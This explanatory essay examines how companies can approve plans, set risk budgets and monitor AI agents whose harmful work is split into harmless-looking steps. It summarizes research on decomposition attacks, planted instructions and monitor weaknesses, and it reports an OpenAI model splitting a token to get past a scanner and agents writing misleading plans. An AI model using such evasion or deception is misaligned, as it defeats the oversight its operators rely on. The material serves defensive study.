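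The theory doesn't determine how large the budget should be. The US Census Bureau chose a total budget of 19.61 for the population figures that states used to redraw voting districts after the 2020 census. A budget of that size allows some results to be over 300 million times as likely with one database as with the other. The actual risk was probably far smaller, since the bound describes the worst case, but the example shows that a proven bound can be too loose to give much reassurance.

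### What a risk budget for an agent would need

A company might want to give an agent a risk budget, subtract each action's risk from it, and stop the agent when the budget runs out. Differential privacy uses a budget this way, but most harms have no equivalent of ε, the number it uses to bound privacy loss.

The loss from one answer is at most 0.1, whatever the researcher has already learned. The harm from deleting a backup, however, depends on which other backups still exist. Suppose the company counts each deletion as a risk of 0.0004, the risk it would create if all three original copies were intact. Two deletions add up to 0.0008, which is within a budget of 0.001, but the real risk is now 0.02. The company could instead count every deletion at its worst case, the loss of the last copy, but then the agent could never delete anything. The hospital avoids this problem because adding noise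 to its answers keeps even the worst case small, but the company can't add noise to a deletion.

If there is an upper limit on each action's chance of causing a serious incident, given everything that happened before it, then the chance of at least one incident is no more than the sum of those limits. For 200 actions with a limit of 1 in 20,000 each, the sum is 1%, and this holds even if the actions aren't independent. But to support the 1 in 20,000 figure with 95% confidence from experience alone, a company would need about 60,000 comparable actions without an incident. It might collect that many for routine file edits, but not for the unusual actions that are most worrying.

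Different harms also have no common unit. Nobody knows how many insulted customers equal one leaked password, and a single score would let an agent do more damage to security if it was polite to customers. It would be safer to set several cumulative limits, each in a unit the company can count, such as dollars, remaining copies, or customer records sent outside.

British Columbia's cap is a fairly good model for such a budget. The area cleared is a crude measure of harm to caribou, but the regulator can read it from an application before anyone clears the land. An agent's budget could likewise count each step when the reviewer approves it, at the maximum the approval allows. Permission to email 5,000 customers would use up 5,000 emails of the budget even if the agent writes to only ten, and the company could restore the unused amount when the permission expires. All agents and sub-agents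 would have to share one budget with any people doing the same kind of work. For harms that interact, such as lost backups, the company should track the current state and recalculate the risk before each step.

The company also has to plan for the budget running out. Stopping halfway can be the worst outcome, as with the half-replaced database, so the company should set aside enough at the start to complete or reverse whatever the agent begins. It must also decide whether the budget ever refills. A spending limit can reset every month because new income arrives, but a budget for disclosures shouldn't refill just because time has passed, since a leaked customer record stays leaked.

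## Approving an agent's plan before it acts

A budget limits how much an agent can do, but a reviewer can't tell from the remaining balance what the agent is trying to achieve. Under plan approval, the agent describes its whole plan before it starts, and a person or another model reviews it. If the steps would be harmful in combination, the reviewer can reject the plan while the company still has its backups and old contracts.

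### How agents ask for permission now

Most permission requests are still about single actions. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent stops before most file edits, shell commands and network access. According to Anthropic, users accepted 93% of these prompts in early 2026 and 97% by August. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how approval fatigue, the tendency to read prompts less carefully as they accumulate, appeared within weeks. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

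Both Anthropic and OpenAI have responded mainly by asking people for approval less often. A sandbox cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. OpenAI's Codex can send requests to leave its sandbox to a reviewing model. With this reviewer, Codex stops to ask a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval, according to Trębacz and colleagues. OpenAI describes the change as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", and each review still covers a single request.

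People who get fewer approval prompts don't necessarily answer them better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 35 participants wrote standing rules for an agent beforehand, which cut their prompts from 18 to about 11. But 33 of them still approved at least one action that went beyond what the agent should have done. The agent carried out 148 such actions, 133 of them after asking a participant and getting approval.

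Approval prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files, and finds user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of them, the user had told the agent to stop asking. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code that file contains.

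Users seem to read plans more critically, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of them. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan, but normally can't edit anything. The user can rewrite the plan, send it back with comments, or approve it and choose whether to check each edit. xAI's *Plan Mode* works similarly, and the agent can switch to it on its own when a task looks ambiguous.

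The 39% figure is encouraging but hard to interpret. A user may reject a plan because it solves the wrong problem, not because it is dangerous, and people who ask for a plan probably intend to read it. Also, approving a plan in Claude Code only switches the session to another permission mode, where that mode's ordinary step review applies.

### A procedure in six stages

A company that wants plan approval to stop splitting needs more than a plan and an "approve" button. The following procedure combines plan approval with what courts and regulators have learned:

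1. The agent states its goal, the end state it intends to leave behind, the money, data and access it will use, and every step that nobody can undo. The end state includes continuing costs.
2. The reviewer decides what the whole plan is, which may include earlier work, likely later steps and what other agents are doing.
3. The reviewer judges the combined effect of all those steps from a fixed baseline.
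4. The reviewer approves the plan within stated limits, such as which systems the agent may change, how much it may spend, who may receive data, and when the approval expires.
5. If the agent needs to go outside those limits, or discovers that an important assumption was wrong, it stops and the reviewer looks at the whole plan again.
6. The agent also stops before each irreversible step, even one in the approved plan, so that the reviewer can check that the reasons for allowing it still hold.

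Other recommendations already include parts of this approach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists reviewing plans before execution and flagging irreversible actions among its forms of human oversight. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a plan preview, a separate confirmation for irreversible or ambiguous steps, and a preference for reversible actions. An agent that moves files to a recycle bin instead of erasing them, or does a dry run first, needs to stop for approval less often.

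The reviewer has to decide what the plan is before judging its effects, as the English court insisted in the case of the bridge with no road. The agent can propose where the plan begins and ends, but the reviewer should make the decision.

The limits in stage four have to be specific. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its reviewing model had let through and found that the model had usually detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) but hadn't mentioned force-pushing, which overwrites a project's shared history. To clear a blocked action in Claude Code, a user must now name both the action and what makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers only that action.

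Storing the limits outside the conversation is also safer. Claude Code's reviewing model obeys an instruction such as "don't push", but it finds the instruction by rereading the conversation each time, so the instruction can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation to save space. Anthropic tells users who need a firm guarantee to write a blocking rule.

Even a firm rule can allow more than its author intended. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, was allowed to contact Anthropic's servers because it needed them to work. An outside report showed that instructions hidden in a file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those same servers. Anthropic had approved the address without considering everything an agent could do there. It is therefore better to limit an agent to "may copy the archive to our account at the new supplier" than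 to "may contact the new supplier".

### Four questions to ask about each step

The tests that courts use to identify a divided project can help the reviewer decide which steps belong together. They translate into four questions about a plan or an action log:

- **Would this step be worth taking alone?** If not, the reviewer should join it to the steps that give it a use, as with a section of road that leads nowhere.
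- **Does its justification borrow benefits from later steps?** If so, the harm and cost of those later steps belong in the same review.
- **Does it make a later step hard to refuse?** If so, the reviewer should decide on the later step now, while refusing is still cheap.
- **Does an exempt category hold part of the plan?** Most exempt steps are harmless, but the reviewer should count any that do part of the work of a larger plan, as the pipeline company's "maintenance" did.

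### A storage plan in twelve steps

Suppose the company that wants to cut its storage costs lets its agent read anything, delete single files it judges redundant, change storage settings and spend up to $500, all without asking. The company has three backup copies of its customer database and wants to keep at least two. It also pays a supplier $10,000 a year to store an archive of old documents.

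The table shows an invented log of the agent's work. Under step review, seven of the twelve steps fall into an exempt category and never reach a reviewer. Suppose the agent had instead submitted the same twelve steps as a plan before starting.

| Step | Worth taking alone? | Borrows later benefits? | Makes a later step hard to refuse? | Exempt? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List all files with their sizes and dates | Yes | No | No | Yes | Separate: allow |
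| 2. Delete temporary files that programs recreate when needed | Yes | No | No | Yes | Separate: allow |
| 3. Compress last year's server logs | Yes | No | No | No | Separate: allow |
| 4. Delete backup A | Yes | No | No | Yes | Allow, with its own stop |
| 5. Buy a $450 tool for moving archives | No | Yes | No | Yes | Part of the move: refuse |
| 6. Open a free three-month account with a new supplier | No | Yes | No | Yes | Part of the move: refuse |
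| 7. Copy the archive to the new supplier | Hardly | Yes | No | No | Part of the move: refuse |
| 8. Cancel an unused $40-a-month storage add-on | Yes | No | No | No | Separate: allow |
| 9. Cancel the old supplier's contract | No | No | Yes | No | Part of the move: refuse |
| 10. Delete backup B | Yes | No | No | Yes | Refuse |
| 11. Empty the recycle bin after one day instead of 30 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Allow later |
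| 12. Accept the new supplier's $15,000-a-year plan | No | No | No | No | Part of the move: refuse |

Listing files, deleting temporary ones, compressing logs and cancelling the unused add-on should stay separate. They share only the goal of saving money, and if the reviewer grouped them with the other steps, the company would wait for harmless savings while people argued about the archive.

The five steps that change the supplier belong together. The agent justifies buying the tool by the $10,000 a year that the company will save by cancelling the old contract, so the reviewer has to count the new supplier's bill as well. In the first year the company would pay $450 for the tool and $11,250 for nine months of storage, a total of $11,700. After that it would pay $15,000 a year. The move costs more than staying, even with the free period, so the reviewer refuses all five steps.

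Copying the archive would, on its own, give the company a spare copy for three months. That is a weak reason to do it, like the temporary construction jobs that the English planners offered as a reason to build their bridge.

The reviewer allows one backup deletion and refuses the other, although both get the same answers to all four questions. The questions are about whether one step depends on another, and neither deletion depends on the other. In stage three, the reviewer counts the copies that would be left at the end and finds only one, when the company wants two. It doesn't matter which deletion the reviewer refuses.

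Emptying the recycle bin sooner also saves money on its own, but it would make a mistaken deletion permanent after a day. The reviewer therefore allows the change only once 30 days have passed since the agent's last deletion.

The agent now has permission for six of the twelve steps. It stops before deleting backup A, and the reviewer confirms that copies B and C still exist and that somebody can restore the database from them. If another agent has removed copy C in the meantime, the approval no longer holds. Similarly, if the new supplier had offered a good price and the reviewer had approved the move, the agent would wait to cancel the old contract until someone had opened a few documents from the new copy.

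An agent could easily leave the $15,000 bill out of its plan, because the bill arrives three months later. This is why the agent describes an end state in the first stage. If it writes "archive stored with the new supplier", the reviewer has an obvious reason to ask what that will cost next year.

### A test of judging whole plans

In *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, a paper for a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues tested whether a model that reads a whole plan can catch what checks on single steps miss. An employee sends one ordinary-sounding request to a planning model, which divides the work into three subtasks for other agents. In one case, the employee asks for live customer account figures that board members can open on their own devices. The plan extracts the records, reformats them and publishes them to an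 outside service. Together, these subtasks expose personal data without the agreement that company policy requires.

The researchers generated 14 such requests about finance, security and personnel. Two small safety classifiers screened all 42 subtasks and flagged none. A separate language model then read each complete plan and had to name the policy clause the plan broke. It judged 10 of the 14 plans unsafe and was uncertain about the other four. It passed all eight harmless plans the researchers had written for comparison.

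Ahad and colleagues report that their defence detected all 10 confirmed attacks, but they counted an attack as confirmed only if the plan judge called it unsafe, so the judge could not have missed one. A simple rule-based check that traced where data went in each plan provides better evidence, because it was not part of that definition. It flagged nine of the 10 attacks and none of the harmless plans. The judge also flagged none of the eight harmless plans, but this is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, since a judge that wrongly flags 31% of harmless plans would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the eight.

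The paper also claims that no improvement in judging single steps could close the gap. That is true of plans in which every step looks innocent, but a good step reviewer might have stopped many of the plans in this study. When a language model scored the subtasks one at a time, it gave at least one of them a high score for policy violation in 12 of the 14 scenarios. The study used a 20-billion-parameter planner and a 7-billion-parameter judge, both far weaker than the models in current products, and did not involve a live system.

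When the researchers asked the planning model about its own plans, it found no fault with any of the 14, so the agent that writes a plan shouldn't be its only reviewer. The researchers recommend rejecting a plan automatically when the judge's confidence is above 85% and sending borderline cases to a person. At that threshold, the judge would have rejected four of the 10 attacks on its own and left the other six to a person.

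### Plans change

An agent often learns what a task involves only by starting it. Environmental agencies have the same difficulty with large programmes. An agency that wants to open a region to wind farms can't study the effect of each turbine before anyone has chosen a site. In the United States, it can first assess the programme, including the combined effect of the likely wind farms, and later assess each site in less detail. Lawyers call this tiering. Since 2023, federal law has let agencies rely on a programme review for five years without re-evaluating it, unless substantial new circumstances or information arise.

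A company could review an agent's long task in the same way. If the task is to move the archives of twelve departments, the reviewer can first approve the whole programme, with a total cost and a list of data that must not leave the company. The reviewer then briefly reviews each department's move once the agent has looked at the files. The approval should expire after days or weeks instead of five years.

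When review happens in stages, the hard questions may never get answered. For example, an official can tell objectors that it is too early to discuss a site, and later that the programme has already settled the matter. To prevent this, the reviewer can write down each question that the first review postpones, and block the agent from starting the related work until someone has answered the question.

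Intermediate checks may save time. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 participants supervised agents on multi-step tasks. They finished 13.54% faster when they confirmed the work at points along the way, and 81% preferred this. The study measured speed and satisfaction but not whether people caught harmful plans.

An agent should be able to make small changes to an approved plan without asking for approval again, because some changes are improvements. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs in which a coding agent tried to fix bugs, usually with a standard plan in its instructions. The plan generally helped, but the agent fixed some bugs only without it. The plan told the agent to reproduce each bug first, and in these cases it wrote a faulty test and then kept trying to satisfy it. An agent with permission to copy an archive should be free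 to change the order of the files or try another tool, but it should need new approval to use a different supplier or spend more.

Agents don't reliably stay within a written plan by themselves. In the same study, compliance varied between models and was 13% lower on a harder set of problems. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and improved results. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined 6,541 code changes by agents and found that the agents followed their projects' written instructions 59.8% of the time on average. These studies cover ordinary programming practices, and an agent may follow a safety limit more reliably than a request to run tests in a certain order, but the software around the agent should still enforce the limits.

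*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes one such design, called plan-then-execute. One model writes the plan, a person or another program inspects it, and a separate, often simpler program carries it out. If that program can perform only the approved steps, the agent has to submit a new plan to do anything else. But a program this restricted can't adapt to surprises, which is why many designs allow some freedom within each step.

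### The plan may be false or incomplete

An agent can lie about a harmful plan to get it approved, and people may not notice. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions may send a reviewer requests that look harmless, and it could presumably write a harmless-looking plan too. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of 248 people using an AI assistant for everyday tasks such as booking flights, He, Demartini and Gadiraju found that users could repair imperfect plans, but that plausible plans misled them into trusting the assistant when it was wrong. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a small preliminary study, found signs that people trusted a plan more after the model had refined it but judged it no more accurately.

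If an agent may do only what its approved plan describes, it has little to gain by leaving a step out of the plan, because it would not have permission to take that step. This is a large advantage over treating the plan as background information.

Limits don't help if the agent describes a step falsely, for instance by calling the last good backup a duplicate. The reviewer should therefore get important facts from the company's own records instead of the agent's account. An honest agent can also be wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, notes that a formal check of a plan may rely on an inaccurate model of the system. Facts can also change after approval. For example, a tool that runs on another company's servers may behave differently a week later. The reviewer should therefore check the facts again before any irreversible step.

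The agent can also split its work between plans. It could submit one plan to copy the archive to a new supplier, and a month later a second plan to cancel the old contract. Each might pass on its own, just as single steps do. Because a plan covers more than a single step, plan approval leaves fewer places to split the work, but the reviewer still has to compare every new plan with earlier ones, ask the same four questions across them, and keep measuring from the same baseline.

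### Plan review is slow, and reviewers tire

Most tasks would not justify the time needed to write and read a plan. xAI advises users to skip plan mode for obvious bug fixes and simple changes. A company could require approval only for work that includes an irreversible step, sends data outside the company or spends more than a set amount. It should apply these criteria to related tasks combined over a period, or the agent could avoid review by keeping each task small.

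Some of the time spent on planning also saves time later. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, describes "co-planning", in which the developer and the agent agree on goals before the agent starts. Developers do this partly because agents left alone often make poor choices where the instructions have gaps.

Fatigue is harder to avoid. Users probably read plans carefully partly because they see so few, and a person who had to approve fifty a day might soon approve them as carelessly as permission prompts. A study by He and colleagues found that taking part in planning and execution was mentally demanding and made people less confident in their decisions. Long explanations won't help much, because the practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often skipped the reasoning that agents displayed when there was too much of it.

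Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. When an automatic filter sent all 125 actions to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones did. The result follows from the simulation's assumption about how reviewers tire, so the exact figures mean little. But the Claude Code testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, which suggests that the assumption is roughly right.

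The simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue. If the filter sends most routine actions to the reviewer, a malicious action hidden behind 50 harmless ones gets through 40% of the time. An agent could similarly bury a contract cancellation in a 200-step plan. The reviewer should first see a single page with the end state, the total cost and the irreversible steps, and should feel free to send back a plan that is too long to understand. A model can read the plans first, so that people see only those that have serious consequences or that the model is unsure about.

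### Which parts have been tested on agents

The evidence covers some stages of the procedure much better than others. Zhu and Wang's checker, which compared an agent's next subgoal with what the user had approved, probably comes closest to testing several stages together.

| Stage | Evidence from agents | What rests on analogy or argument |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the goal, end state, resources and irreversible steps | Products already ask for plans, and He and colleagues found that users can repair some of them | That these particular items lead to better decisions |
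| Deciding what the whole plan is | No direct test | The four questions, which come from court cases |
| Judging the combined effect | Ahad and colleagues tested a judge on 14 attack plans and eight harmless ones, all simulated | The fixed baseline, which comes from environmental assessment |
| Approving within limits | Zhu and Wang's checker rejected most of the plans that drifted from their task | Expiry dates and shared limits for several agents |
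| Reopening the plan after a departure | Liu and colleagues found that agents depart from plans and that reminders help | Staged review, which comes from environmental law |
| Stopping before irreversible steps | Reviewing models block most plainly dangerous commands | That a stop works better when the reviewer knows the whole plan |

A company could test the procedure on its own reviewers fairly cheaply, much as Anthropic tested attention to permission prompts. It could take a consequential plan, split it into steps that look harmless, and plant it among ordinary work. It could then show half the reviewers the separate steps and the other half the whole plan, and compare how many in each group refuse it.

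## Monitoring the whole sequence while the agent works

A reviewer who approves a plan sees only what the agent intended at the start. Agents depart from their plans, and much of their work never has a plan, so someone also has to watch the steps as they happen. A monitor can do this by reading the action log and judging where the steps are heading. In tests on split tasks, monitors that read the full log flag nearly all the harmful runs. But they often flag them at an awkward point in the run, and they raise so many false alarms that a company can't stop every run they flag.

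### Choices in building a monitor

The designer has to decide how much of the log the monitor sees. A monitor that sees only the latest action can't recognize a split plan, but rereading the whole log at every message takes a lot of computation. Suppose a log has 100 messages of 300 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). A monitor that reads each message once reads 30,000 tokens. One that rereads the whole log at every message reads about 1.5 million tokens, or about 150 million if the log has 1,000 messages. One way to reduce the computation is to shorten what the final judge reads. Pramod and colleagues tested a design in which a model picks at least five telling quotes from the log, and a second call to the model judges only those quotes and the user's original request.

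The designer also chooses how often the monitor gives a verdict. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor originally read each session after it had ended and sent suspicious cases to people. Reviewing finished sessions is useful for learning about failures but can't prevent them. Infrequent checks during a session can also come too late. When an agent obeyed instructions planted in a document or email, it typically went from announcing the harmful action to taking it within two messages. A monitor that checks every tenth message has about a one in five chance of checking in time.

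A monitor can keep a running record instead of rereading the log. The record might be a summary, a list of the most suspicious steps or a count of the backups left. This takes less compute, and the record can carry over from one session to the next.

Finally, the monitor can judge either the words in the log or the agent's actions. This choice matters most when the log contains planted instructions. In tests by Pramod and colleagues, the harmless runs in this category contained a planted instruction, as the harmful ones did, but the agent ignored it. A monitor that read the full history and rated how malicious the tasks were overall gave 63% of these harmless runs the highest possible score.

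Researchers often summarize such results with AUC, the chance that a monitor rates a random harmful run as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5. On planted instructions, the monitor scored 0.52 when it rated the tasks overall, but the same model scored 0.985 when asked to rate the agent's latest action instead. On split tasks, the change made almost no difference (0.960 and 0.952), so there is little reason not to ask about the latest action.

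### A cheap monitor that reads the requests so far

Early results were discouraging. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, a 2025 workshop paper, tested ordinary language models as monitors on 50 agent tasks. The best reached 86% accuracy, and more capable models were not reliably better. Mixing in unrelated harmless requests sharply reduced accuracy. The paper called for specially trained monitors.

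Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reached a much more optimistic conclusion in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026. They collected 4,634 tasks covering agent work, image generation and question answering, each with a version divided into harmless-looking requests. The divided versions succeeded against GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, 87% of the time on average.

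Their monitor is a small model with a carefully written prompt. After each request, it reads all the user's requests so far, estimates the probability that they serve a harmful goal, and stops the run if the estimate passes a threshold. This defence succeeded 93% of the time, more often than Llama Guard 4, Meta's safety classifier, or OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. It also cut costs by 90% and delay by 50%, and it still worked when unrelated tasks were mixed in. The researchers called guarding against split tasks "surprisingly easy".

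The 93% figure depends partly on how the monitor was scored. Pramod and colleagues point out that a flag counted as a success if it came at or before the request that made the harmful goal achievable, so flagging the first request earned full credit. The agent part of the data also contained only the user's requests, not what the agent did in response.

Pramod and colleagues therefore ran nine versions of the prompts on full agent logs, using Gemma 4, a small open model from Google. They allowed each monitor to flag at most 10% of harmless runs. Four versions could not meet that limit at any threshold. The other five still flagged 93% to 95% of the harmful runs, but only 6% to 26% of the harmful runs got their first flag at what the researchers considered the right time.

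### Flagging a plan at the right time

Pramod and colleagues defined the right time to flag as a window in each harmful log. The window opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself, and closes with the tool call that carries out the overall goal. In the deceptive email case, the agent drafts the email at message 14, but drafting it is not harmful in itself. The window opens at message 25, when the agent sets out to send the email, and closes at message 68, when it passes the stolen data to the attacker, so a flag at message 71 would be too late. The median window was 10 messages long for split tasks and two for planted instructions.

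Their collection of about 6,200 logs includes 1,165 runs of divided tasks, half of them harmful, and another 582 harmful runs with harmless requests mixed in. It also includes 2,828 runs with planted instructions and 1,644 in which the agent refuses to continue. The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. The table shows four of them, with Gemma as the monitor and at most 10% of harmless runs flagged.

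| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Split tasks flagged at any point | Split tasks flagged in the window | Planted instructions flagged in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message | The agent's action | 78% | 33% | 62% |
| Full history | The overall intention | 96% | 17% | No usable threshold |
| Full history | The agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | 95% |
| Selected quotes | How suspicious the agent is | 93% | 50% | 90% |

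Letting a monitor see the history raises detection of split tasks from 78% to about 95%, which is good evidence for monitoring the whole sequence. These monitors are much worse at flagging at the right time. Even the best one raised its first flag within the window in only half of the harmful runs. With a different model, Qwen3.6, the best result was 54%, or 56% without the mixed-in requests.

These timing figures are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best timing on the test data. A company has to choose its threshold in advance. When the researchers instead set thresholds in advance on a separate set of harmless runs, the best monitors flagged 38% of harmful runs in the window with Gemma and 40% with Qwen3.6.

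Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. Each of the main monitors flagged late in at most 3% of harmful runs. The researchers read 21 of the early flags. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting the deceptive message or looking for someone's login details. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was slightly late. Only one, on an agent reading its own user's mailbox, was plainly unjustified.

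Scoring an early flag as a failure therefore seems too harsh. Stopping a harmful run during preparation prevents all of the harm, and the false-alarm rate already counts the harmless runs that a monitor interrupts. But a person who checks an early flag may find only an unsent draft, decide that nothing is wrong and let the agent continue, so that no warning is left when the harm begins. It would be better to treat an early flag as a reason to watch the rest of the run more closely, and to require a new decision if the agent goes on to do something that can't be undone.

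Small monitors can detect split tasks. Both full-history monitors kept an AUC of at least 0.90 with a model of only 2 billion parameters, although the one that judged actions got noticeably worse at recognizing planted instructions. Asking the monitor to reason at length made it write 38 to 113 times as much text, but improved AUC only slightly with Gemma and lowered it slightly with Qwen3.6.

### Refused requests and invented logs

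Monitors also flag many runs in which the agent refuses to continue with a harmful task. Pramod and colleagues copied harmful logs up to a certain point and then had the agent refuse. When it refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these runs with most models, far above the 10% limit for ordinary harmless runs. The monitors raised these flags before the refusal, again in response to the same sort of preparation.

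The full-history monitor that judged the overall intention was worse, flagging 82% to 99% with nearly every model. It usually rated the refusal message itself at 8 or more out of 10. If an agent writes that it won't continue because the requests look like fraud, a monitor checking for fraud counts that statement as evidence of fraud.

Whether such a flag is a false alarm depends on its purpose. If it is meant to prevent harmful actions, it is a false alarm, because the agent has already stopped and reading the log takes a reviewer's time away from real cases. But it can still help identify users who may try again in another session, since the user did ask for something harmful. A company could record these cases on the user's account without alerting anyone immediately.

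The logs are also mostly invented, because Gemma wrote nearly all the agent's messages and made up the results of its tool calls. For the split tasks, Gemma was given the harmful goal, which could have left clues that real logs wouldn't contain. To check, the researchers had Gemma rewrite 50 harmful runs without being told the goal. The monitor flagged 40 of the new versions, compared with 42 of the originals. This suggests that the monitor didn't rely much on such clues, but it doesn't show that the logs resemble real work.

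Another language model, Claude Opus 5, decided where the window opens in each split task. A model from OpenAI chose the same message in only 27 of 40 cases, and opening the window just four messages earlier raised the scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points. The timing results are therefore rougher than the detection results.

These studies test only malicious plans, which is their largest gap as evidence about splitting in general. The monitors are prompted to score how malicious or harmful something is. An agent that deletes twelve backups one at a time to save money isn't being malicious, so a monitor could reasonably give every deletion the lowest score. To catch this kind of splitting, the monitor should be prompted to judge whether the company would approve the combined result. Ordinary software should count the remaining backups, since a language model reading thousands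 of messages may miscount them.

### How many alarms are false

Harmful runs are rare, so a monitor with a 10% false-alarm rate flags mostly harmless ones. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million runs a year and one in 10,000 is harmful, which makes 100 harmful runs and 999,900 harmless ones. The full-history monitor that judges the latest action would flag 94.3% of the harmful runs, or about 94. It would also flag 10% of the harmless runs, or 99,990, which is more than 1,000 false alarms for each harmful run it catches.

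If a person took five minutes to check each flag, checking them all would take about 8,300 hours a year, or four people working full time. Each of them would see a real case roughly every two weeks. Like people who answer permission prompts, they would probably tire and miss many of the 94 real cases.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that one run in 10,000 is harmful. If one run in 100 were harmful, the monitor would catch 9,430 and raise 99,000 false alarms, so about one flag in twelve would be real. A company might see rates like that for a narrow group of risky tasks, so it should use the sensitive monitor where harm is more likely, such as in runs that handle payments or customer data.

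Raising the threshold doesn't always help. At the original rate of harmful runs, for half of the flags to be real, the monitor would have to catch 94% of harmful runs while flagging only about one harmless run in 10,000. The monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested fell far short of this. With Gemma, they ran three main monitors on two kinds of threat, and in five of the six combinations no threshold kept false alarms to 2%, because too many harmless runs got the maximum score.

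Raising the alarm threshold by one point can change a monitor's results sharply. With a threshold of 9 out of 10, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, flagged about 14% of harmless runs. With a threshold of 10, it flagged none of them but caught only 55% of the harmful ones. The test had about 130 harmless runs, too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of zero from one of 2%. At 2%, a million harmless runs would produce about 20,000 false alarms.

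### What to do with a flag

With so many false alarms, a single flag from a monitor like this can't justify blocking a run, let alone closing an account. If the company blocked every flagged run, one in ten harmless jobs would fail. A flag can justify a short pause while a slower, more capable model reads the whole log. A 30-second pause in 100,000 harmless runs would annoy people slightly, but waiting an hour for a human reviewer each time would make the agents much less useful.

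Suppose the second model clears 99% of the false alarms and confirms 90% of the real cases. People would then have about 1,085 flags a year to check, 85 of them real, which one person could reasonably handle. But the second model may do worse than this, because runs that mislead the first may well mislead it too. It will also miss some harm, as Claude Code's two-stage reviewer does.

The company can also let most of a flagged run continue and hold only the steps that nobody can undo. The agent could go on reading files and writing drafts while a reviewer decides whether it may send an email. This works well with early flags, because the reviewer has more evidence by the time the decision matters. The company should block the agent only when a person or a second model has confirmed the problem, or when an action would break a definite limit, such as deleting the second-to-last backup.

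OpenAI has moved from reviewing sessions afterwards towards intervening while they run. After its long-running model split an access token to get past a scanner, the company added a monitor that can pause a session and notify the user. In a report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the company concludes that someone must check both whether each action is allowed and what outcome the sequence is working toward. When OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity.

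The replay used known failures, so it is weak evidence about new ones. Mowshowitz also objects that a capable model with unlimited attempts and a way to see what gets flagged will eventually find a sequence that passes. The monitor should therefore record failed attempts and treat a series of them as a reason to end the session.

### Steps in different sessions, accounts and agents

A monitor that reads one complete log still misses a plan spread over several logs. Criminals have split malicious work across several sessions of commercial AI tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*. Ordinary work can also end up in several logs, when a user starts a new session every morning or an agent hands parts of a job to sub-agents.

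Sub-agents are probably the easiest case to monitor. The main agent has to send each of them a request, so its log contains all the parts of the plan. Pramod and colleagues call this log "the natural place to watch". If one company controls all the agents, it can also merge their logs by time and have a monitor read the result as a single run. If some of the agents belong to someone else, the company has only the messages those agents exchange with its own.

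Anthropic has used summaries to monitor one person's activity across sessions. When it released a feature in October 2024 that lets Claude operate a computer, it had to deal with instructions that are harmless alone but harmful in bulk. A request to click a button on a web page might be part of a test of the page, or of a click farm, which fakes clicks on advertisements for money. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company looks for such patterns. A model first condenses each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, into a few hundred tokens. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries in a single prompt and writes a report on what the user is doing overall. The report sorts possible harms by severity and cites typical interactions so that a person can check the originals.

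The instructions list known harms but also tell the model to report anything else clearly harmful. This helped it flag attempts to buy materials for explosives, a harm the list did not explicitly cover. At the time, the worst misuse Anthropic had found, excluding activity by known testers, was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, for deciding whether there was harm. At that rate, about 20 of every 500 summaries would not be accurate enough. In its post, Anthropic describes the overall reports as highly reliable but gives no rate of false alarms or missed cases. Summaries are especially risky for split plans because the important detail can look trivial when the model writes the summary. In the invoice example, a summary reading "saved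 a report" would leave out that report.csv contained the raw rows.

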